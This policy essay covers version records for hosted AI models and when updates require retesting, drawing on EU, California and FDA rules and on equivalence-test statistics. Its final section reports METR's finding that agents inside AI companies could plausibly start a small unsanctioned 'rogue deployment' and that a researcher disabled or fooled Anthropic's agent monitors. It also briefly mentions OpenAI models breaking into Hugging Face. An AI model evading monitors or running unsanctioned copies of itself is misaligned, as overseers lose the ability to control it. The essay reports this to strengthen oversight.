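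Developers also want to protect trade secrets, such as how they route requests or make models run faster. A version number or hash can show that a component has changed without revealing how it works. A developer can also give the details to an auditor, who publishes a summary. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for details that are too dangerous to publish. Together AI discloses its number formats, which suggests that these, at least, need not be secret. However, Together mostly serves weights that other companies have published, so it has less to protect than OpenAI or Anthropic.

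A third objection is that providers make too many small changes to list. The two extra line breaks that OpenAI found in Codex's tool descriptions had no effect, and thousands of such entries would make the important ones hard to find. A graded change log could help. Software would record the date and component of every change, people would write a short notice when they expect users to see a difference, and a change that affects safety would also need test results. Providers will sometimes choose the wrong grade, as Anthropic might have done with its word limits, so they should also publish the automatic entries and be able to raise a grade later.

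Cost and priorities probably matter as much as these objections. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist their triggers because of compliance costs, greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers about disclosing information such as data sources, costs and working conditions. The developers gave these disclosures low priority unless they helped to sell the product or meet a legal requirement. The interviews were not about version records, but the same incentives probably apply. Large customers could therefore have a large effect by requiring version records in their contracts.

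### A sample version record

The record below is for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on April 17, 2026, the day after Anthropic introduced the word limits. Entries in italics are invented to show the format, and the others come from Anthropic's published accounts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number and date | *CC-0417*, April 17, 2026 |
| Product and build | Claude Code, version 2.1.101 or later |
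| Model name | claude-opus-4-6, pinned; anthropic.claude-opus-4-6-v1 on Amazon Bedrock |
| Release and status | Released February 5, 2026; *active, no retirement date set* |
| Hashes of the weights | *a41c…9e for GPUs, 77d0…3b for TPUs, both from one snapshot* |
| System prompt | *Revision 212*; 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final answers, unless the task needs more |
| Default settings | High reasoning effort since April 7; adaptive thinking since February 9 |
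| Filters and fallback | *Classifier set 31, retuned April 9; flagged requests refused, no fallback* |
| Serving stack | *Release 15; 16-bit arithmetic; three chip families* |
| Safety tests | *Biology: released snapshot, filters off. Deception: earlier checkpoint, estimated difference 2 points* |
| Usage policy | *Revision of January 12, 2026* |
| Latest change | April 16, system prompt, *grade 2*; internal tests found no harm |
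| Later corrections | April 20: limits withdrawn after one evaluation showed a 3% drop |

Providers should add corrections to a record without changing the original entries. A researcher who used Claude Code on April 17 could then see both what Anthropic believed that day and what it learned later. The record should also have a separate field for the system prompt because the prompt can affect safety as well as style, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.1.

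The terms used in the status field need definitions. Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* uses the terms "active", "legacy", "deprecated" and "retired", and describes a legacy model as one that "will no longer receive updates". That definition may now confuse readers, because under Anthropic's current policy a pinned model never receives new weights.

Most of these fields could be public. Developers could share the full system prompt, classifier thresholds and serving stack details only with auditors, and put a revision number in the public record. Anthropic's API already provides a model's identifier, display name and creation date. If each model response also included the record number, testers could log it and notice a documented change halfway through a benchmark.

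## Deciding when a changed model must be tested again

Good version records show that a model has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the old test results apply. Repeating every test after every change would take too long. If a full evaluation takes 20 working days, testing each of OpenAI's six announced updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT would have taken 120 working days, without counting changes to filters, prompts and serving software. Testing only at launch takes much less time, but by April 2025 OpenAI had replaced the model's weights six times since launch.

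A workable rule therefore needs a trigger, a kind of change that makes a new test compulsory. The EU, California and the US medical device regulator each have one.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August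 2028, but enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the provider later does to it belongs to the same model. If OpenAI's GPT-4o updates all came from one pre-training run, they would count as one model under this definition. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risks throughout the model's life. It can't avoid these duties by arguing that an update is too small to make a new model, or by giving the update a new name. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

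The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail on when to test again. Signing it is voluntary, and providers that don't sign have to show in another way that they comply with the Act. A signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report, and repeat the full risk assessment behind it, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. The examples include:

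- further post-training, access to new tools, or more computation for each answer, if these materially change what the model can do or tends to do
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- evidence that the earlier tests were materially inaccurate, or much better test methods.

This list covers more than new weights. Raising the default reasoning effort adds computation, and connecting a model to a laboratory robot adds a tool, so either change could require a new assessment even if the weights stay the same.

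If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If the change has another cause, the provider has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the assessment. It must then send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. The AI Office may allow a provider acting in good faith to send an interim report instead and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

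The provider makes the first decision on whether a change is material, but the code limits its freedom in two ways. First, the provider must state in its original report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for the release would fail. If it justified the release by the strength of its cyber classifier, for example, a weaker classifier would be an obvious condition to list, and the provider could hardly call that change immaterial later. Second, the provider must run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points it chooses in advance. These can be based on time, so a provider could commit to a short test every week whether or not it knows of any change.

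The weekly test matters because a provider can't have grounds to worry about a fault it hasn't noticed. Anthropic had no such grounds when it limited Claude Code's answers in April 2026, because the evaluation that showed a 3% drop came only afterwards. The EU's regulators can also learn of problems late. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

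A provider must also send an updated report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. An older model that still has millions of users may fall outside this deadline once its developer has released several more capable ones.

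The Commission has a different test for companies that modify someone else's model: a company generally takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, notes that few current modifications reach this threshold, although fine-tuning on fairly small datasets has quickly and materially changed some models' capabilities. Training compute is easy to count but a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed.

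### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53*, which the governor approved on September 29, 2025, has a simpler trigger. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. According to National Law Review, this duty is now in effect. The duty applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

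The law sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification. Large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide what qualifies, so each company writes the definition that applies to its own updates. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft calls this a "light-touch approach" that requires explanations without prescribing particular standards.

A developer that substantially modifies a model must publish a report, and can do so on the day of release. It doesn't have to run a prescribed set of new tests first. But according to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover, among other subjects, how the developer assesses risks and safeguards when it decides to deploy a frontier model, and how it revisits the framework itself. A bill analysis by the California Legislature confirms that large developers must also follow their own frameworks. A promise to run new biology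 tests after any further post-training would therefore be enforceable, but a vague framework would leave much less to enforce.

SB 53 probably doesn't cover changes to a service that leave the model's weights unchanged. A new system prompt or a looser filter can make a service more dangerous, but the law defines the model by its training compute, so it would be hard to call the changed service a substantially modified version of that model. The EU's code handles this better because it explicitly mentions tools, computation and safeguards.

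### Change plans for medical devices

US medical-device law is stricter by default. A manufacturer generally needs to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change to an authorised device, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. That would be impractical for software that its maker retrains every few months. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance first issued in December 2024, therefore describes how a manufacturer can get changes approved in advance.

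The manufacturer submits the plan to the FDA with the application for the device. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists its three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. Other modifications can still require a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*.

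The regulator and the manufacturer thus agree on the test months before either knows the result, which makes it harder for the manufacturer to adjust the plan in its own favor. Under SB 53 and, to a lesser extent, the EU's code, a company decides whether an update is important after finishing it, when it is under commercial pressure to release it.

A similar plan for a hosted model might look like this:

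1. **Change.** The provider may move the model to a new type of chip or a new number format, but may not train it further.
2. **Method.** It runs 2,000 fixed questions and 3,000 harmful requests on the old and new set-ups, and goes ahead only if each result stays within a stated margin.
3. **Effects.** Coarser arithmetic could weaken refusals or long reasoning, so the provider tests both separately and keeps the old set-up ready for a quick return.

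Advance plans would work less well for new post-training. A device that looks for tumours in X-rays has one main task, so its maker can list the ways it might fail. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, and nobody can list all the behaviours that further training might alter. An advance plan for OpenAI's April 2025 update would have needed a test for flattery, which the company's standard evaluations didn't include. Advance plans therefore suit frequent, narrow changes to the serving stack, prompts and filters, and using them there would leave more time for full assessments of new weights.

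### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "the same"

All of these rules eventually require someone to judge whether two versions differ enough to matter. Developers already make this comparison when they release a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes "relative" assessments, in which a developer might check whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe enough to release.

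In the EU's code, a similar comparison can help exempt a model from outside evaluation and the six-monthly update. To qualify, the model must count as similarly safe or safer. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than those of an assessed reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", which the code does not quantify. The provider must also not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk.

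An ordinary significance test can miss an important change, and it is a common mistake to conclude from a nonsignificant result that there was none. Suppose the old version answers 140 of 200 questions correctly and the new one answers 134 of the same 200, with 7 wrong answers becoming right and 13 right answers becoming wrong. The score has fallen from 70% to 67%, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 7.4 points to a rise of 1.4. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but it also includes a fall of seven points.

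A test of this size would detect a real three-point fall only about 27% of the time. A test with fewer questions would detect it even less often, which gives a provider that hopes to find no difference an incentive to run a small test.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin *m*, the largest change that would be acceptable. If *D* is the true difference between the versions, the test starts from the assumption that

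$$|D| \ge m$$

and the data have to refute it. In the usual procedure, the tester runs two one-sided tests, one against a fall of *m* or more and one against a rise of *m* or more. At the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*. In the example the interval runs from −6.7 to +0.7 points, so the versions fail a three-point equivalence test. That doesn't prove that they differ either. The tester simply needs more questions.

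When a test has very many questions, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. On 20,000 questions, a fall of half a point would usually be significant, but it would still pass the equivalence test because the whole confidence interval would lie well within three points of zero.

### How many questions a retest needs

Three choices determine the size of an ordinary test: the change it should be able to detect, the acceptable rate of false alarms and the power. Suppose that a tester wants to detect a fall from 70% to 67% with 5% false alarms and 80% power. If the two versions answer different questions, each needs

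$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.2100+0.2211)}{0.03^2}\approx 3{,}750$$

questions. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

Giving both versions the same questions removes most of the work, because the difficulty of the questions no longer adds to the uncertainty. Only questions whose result flips, from right to wrong or the reverse, then contribute. If a share *f* of the questions flips and the score changes by *d*, the number needed is

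$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(f-d^2)}{d^2}$$

If 10% of results flip and the change is three points, this comes to about 860 questions. To use this method, the tester must have kept the old version's result on each question. A laboratory that kept only the total score has to use the larger test, even if it still has the questions.

For equivalence, the constants change to 1.645 and 1.28. If the true scores are the same and 10% of results still flip in both directions, then

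$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.28)^2\,f}{m^2}=\frac{8.56\times0.10}{0.03^2}\approx 950$$

The table gives the number of questions needed per version for 80% power, rounded to the nearest ten or more coarsely. The rows on equivalence and on ruling out a fall assume that each version's true score is 70%.

| Purpose of the test | Different questions | Same questions, 10% flip | Same questions, 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
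| Detect a fall from 70% to 67% | 3,750 | 860 | 1,730 |
| Rule out a fall of 3 points or more | 2,890 | 690 | 1,370 |
| Show equivalence within 3 points | 4,000 | 950 | 1,900 |
| Show equivalence within 1 point | 36,000 | 8,560 | 17,110 |

Cutting the equivalence margin to a third requires nine times as many test questions, and popular benchmarks are often far too small. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions. If 10% of answers change between right and wrong from one version to the next, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in scores extends about 3.7 points each way, so two versions with the same score would fail an equivalence test with a three-point margin.

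A small real change also makes equivalence harder to show. If the new version is truly one point worse, it is still within the three-point margin, but a tester would need about 1,540 paired questions for an 80% chance of showing that. Providers that expect a slight loss should plan for this larger sample.

### How variation between runs changes the count

These calculations treat each version's score as if it came from one stable process. But an unchanged model's score varies between runs, which affects the count in two ways.

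The first is that some answers flip at random. If random flips double the total from 10% to 20%, the required number of questions doubles too, as the table shows. Asking each question several times reduces this noise. Suppose that an unchanged model disagrees with itself on 6% of questions from one run to the next, and that real differences between the versions account for another four points of the 10%. With *K* runs of each version, the tester can replace *f* in the equivalence formula with

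$$0.04+\frac{0.06}{K}$$

Five runs per question reduce this to 0.052, so the tester needs about 500 questions instead of 950. But the number of answers needed from each version rises to about 2,500. Repeating questions is therefore worthwhile mainly when answers are cheap and good questions are scarce, as they are for dangerous biology.

Variation that affects a whole session, such as that caused by a faulty server, is harder to deal with because asking more questions in the same session doesn't average it out. If this variation has a standard deviation of one point between sessions, it alone gives the difference between one session of the old version and one of the new a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Showing equivalence within three points with 80% power requires a total standard deviation of at most about 1.03 points, so no number of questions in these two sessions would be enough.

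The solution is to spread the questions over more sessions. With four sessions for each version, the tester needs about 1,810 questions in total, and with ten sessions about 1,170. These figures assume that the tester knows how much results vary between sessions. A sensible way to find out is to test the old version against itself first, at busy and quiet times. If the unchanged service fails this equivalence test, a failure by the new version would be little evidence that the two versions differ.

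### Why each property needs its own margin

An average score can stay level while one dangerous behaviour changes completely. For example, a safety benchmark might contain 1,000 requests, 20 of which ask for help evading the screening of DNA orders. If a new version stops refusing those 20 but handles 20 requests about insults better, its average doesn't change. SecureBio saw a change of this kind, though toward safer behaviour, between two configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra.

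A tester needs a separate margin for each property that matters, chosen before seeing the results. A margin of three percentage points may be reasonable for general science questions. But if the old version complies with one in 1,000 requests for weapons help, the same margin would allow the new version to comply with 31 in 1,000. A margin of 0.1 percentage points would be more sensible, but ruling out a rise of that size takes about 12,400 attempts on each version.

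A tester who only wants to check that the rate is below a fixed threshold needs fewer attempts. If 3,000 independent attempts produce no harmful answer, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is about 0.1%. The attempts need to cover many different requests, since repeating one prompt 3,000 times would only measure the rate for that prompt.

For dangerous capabilities, the margin can depend on the distance to a danger threshold. If the assessed version was 15 points below the threshold, a four-point rise may not justify another month of testing, but if it was two points below, the same rise would cross the threshold. The code's phrase "negligible margin of error" is risky here because a provider could use an imprecise benchmark's large margin of error to excuse a large rise. The code does tell providers to add a safety margin wide enough to account for measurement errors. The natural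 way to apply this is to require the upper end of the confidence interval, not only the score, to stay within the limit.

Small changes can also add up over successive updates. If five updates each raised a dangerous-capability score by 2.9 points, each would stay within a three-point margin of the version before it, but together they would raise the score by 14.5 points. Each new version should therefore be compared with the last one that had a full assessment. The code's definition of a reference model is consistent with this, since a model released after the code's publication must have completed the full risk assessment to qualify.

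An unchanged model has only about a 1% chance of passing 20 independent equivalence tests, each of a different property, if each test has 80% power. Raising the power to 99% increases this chance to 82%, but each property then needs about 1,980 paired questions instead of 950. Requiring a model to pass on every property keeps the risk of wrongly clearing a changed model low, but it puts the burden of the extra testing on providers whose models haven't changed.

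A tester can limit the cost by starting with small tests. Cheap checks based on one-token requests can run continuously and detect that something has changed, though not which behaviour. After a change is detected, the tester can run a moderate test of the most important properties, then a full assessment if the model fails. Outside testers' access can also increase in steps. Charnock and colleagues think that ordinary access to a model's answers, with minimal background information, might be enough for a minor update, but they would give testers the weights and full documentation after a large gain in capability.

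Ordinary use can reveal problems that none of these tests cover. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at a July 2026 meeting with companies that had signed the code, the AI Office presented ways to use data on models' real use alongside pre-release tests. A sudden rise in one kind of request could show that customers had found a use the provider never tested.

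### Periodic assessment of a whole company

METR proposes assessing companies at regular intervals, whether or not they have just released a model, which would avoid much of the argument over what should trigger a new test. Under the plan in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR would assess each company's risk of losing control of its AI systems, then combine the results into a public report on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first trial, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026.

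According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which confidential information could be made public. In the public report, METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

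METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic review "much more promising" for risks from misaligned models than assessing a single model at its public release. One reason is that companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so an assessment on launch day can come months after the risk began. Periodic review also covers models that a company never releases.

Another reason is that some of the most important safeguards belong to the company rather than to any one model. With modest effort, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its systems for monitoring AI agents, although monitoring the researcher's own notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately. A test of one model snapshot would probably have missed this weakness. The finding remains useful when Anthropic replaces one model with another, as long as the monitoring stays the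 same.

METR's conclusion is too broad for a customer to use in deciding whether a particular endpoint has become worse at medicine or more permissive about weapons. The assessment concerned agents inside four companies, so it provides little evidence about public filters, and its conclusion covers all four companies at once. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between them, which makes the report less useful to a regulator dealing with only one of them.

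The results also go out of date. METR published the report on May 19, 64 days after the assessment period ended, and by then Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and OpenAI GPT-5.5. METR expected the risk to grow substantially within months and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. With two rounds a year, a dangerous change made just after one assessment could go unexamined for about six months unless something else prompted a test.

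The trial was voluntary, and any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with them affected some of its decisions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. A legal duty to take part would prevent quiet withdrawal, but only a test tied to the particular change would show whether last month's biology score still applies to this month's model.
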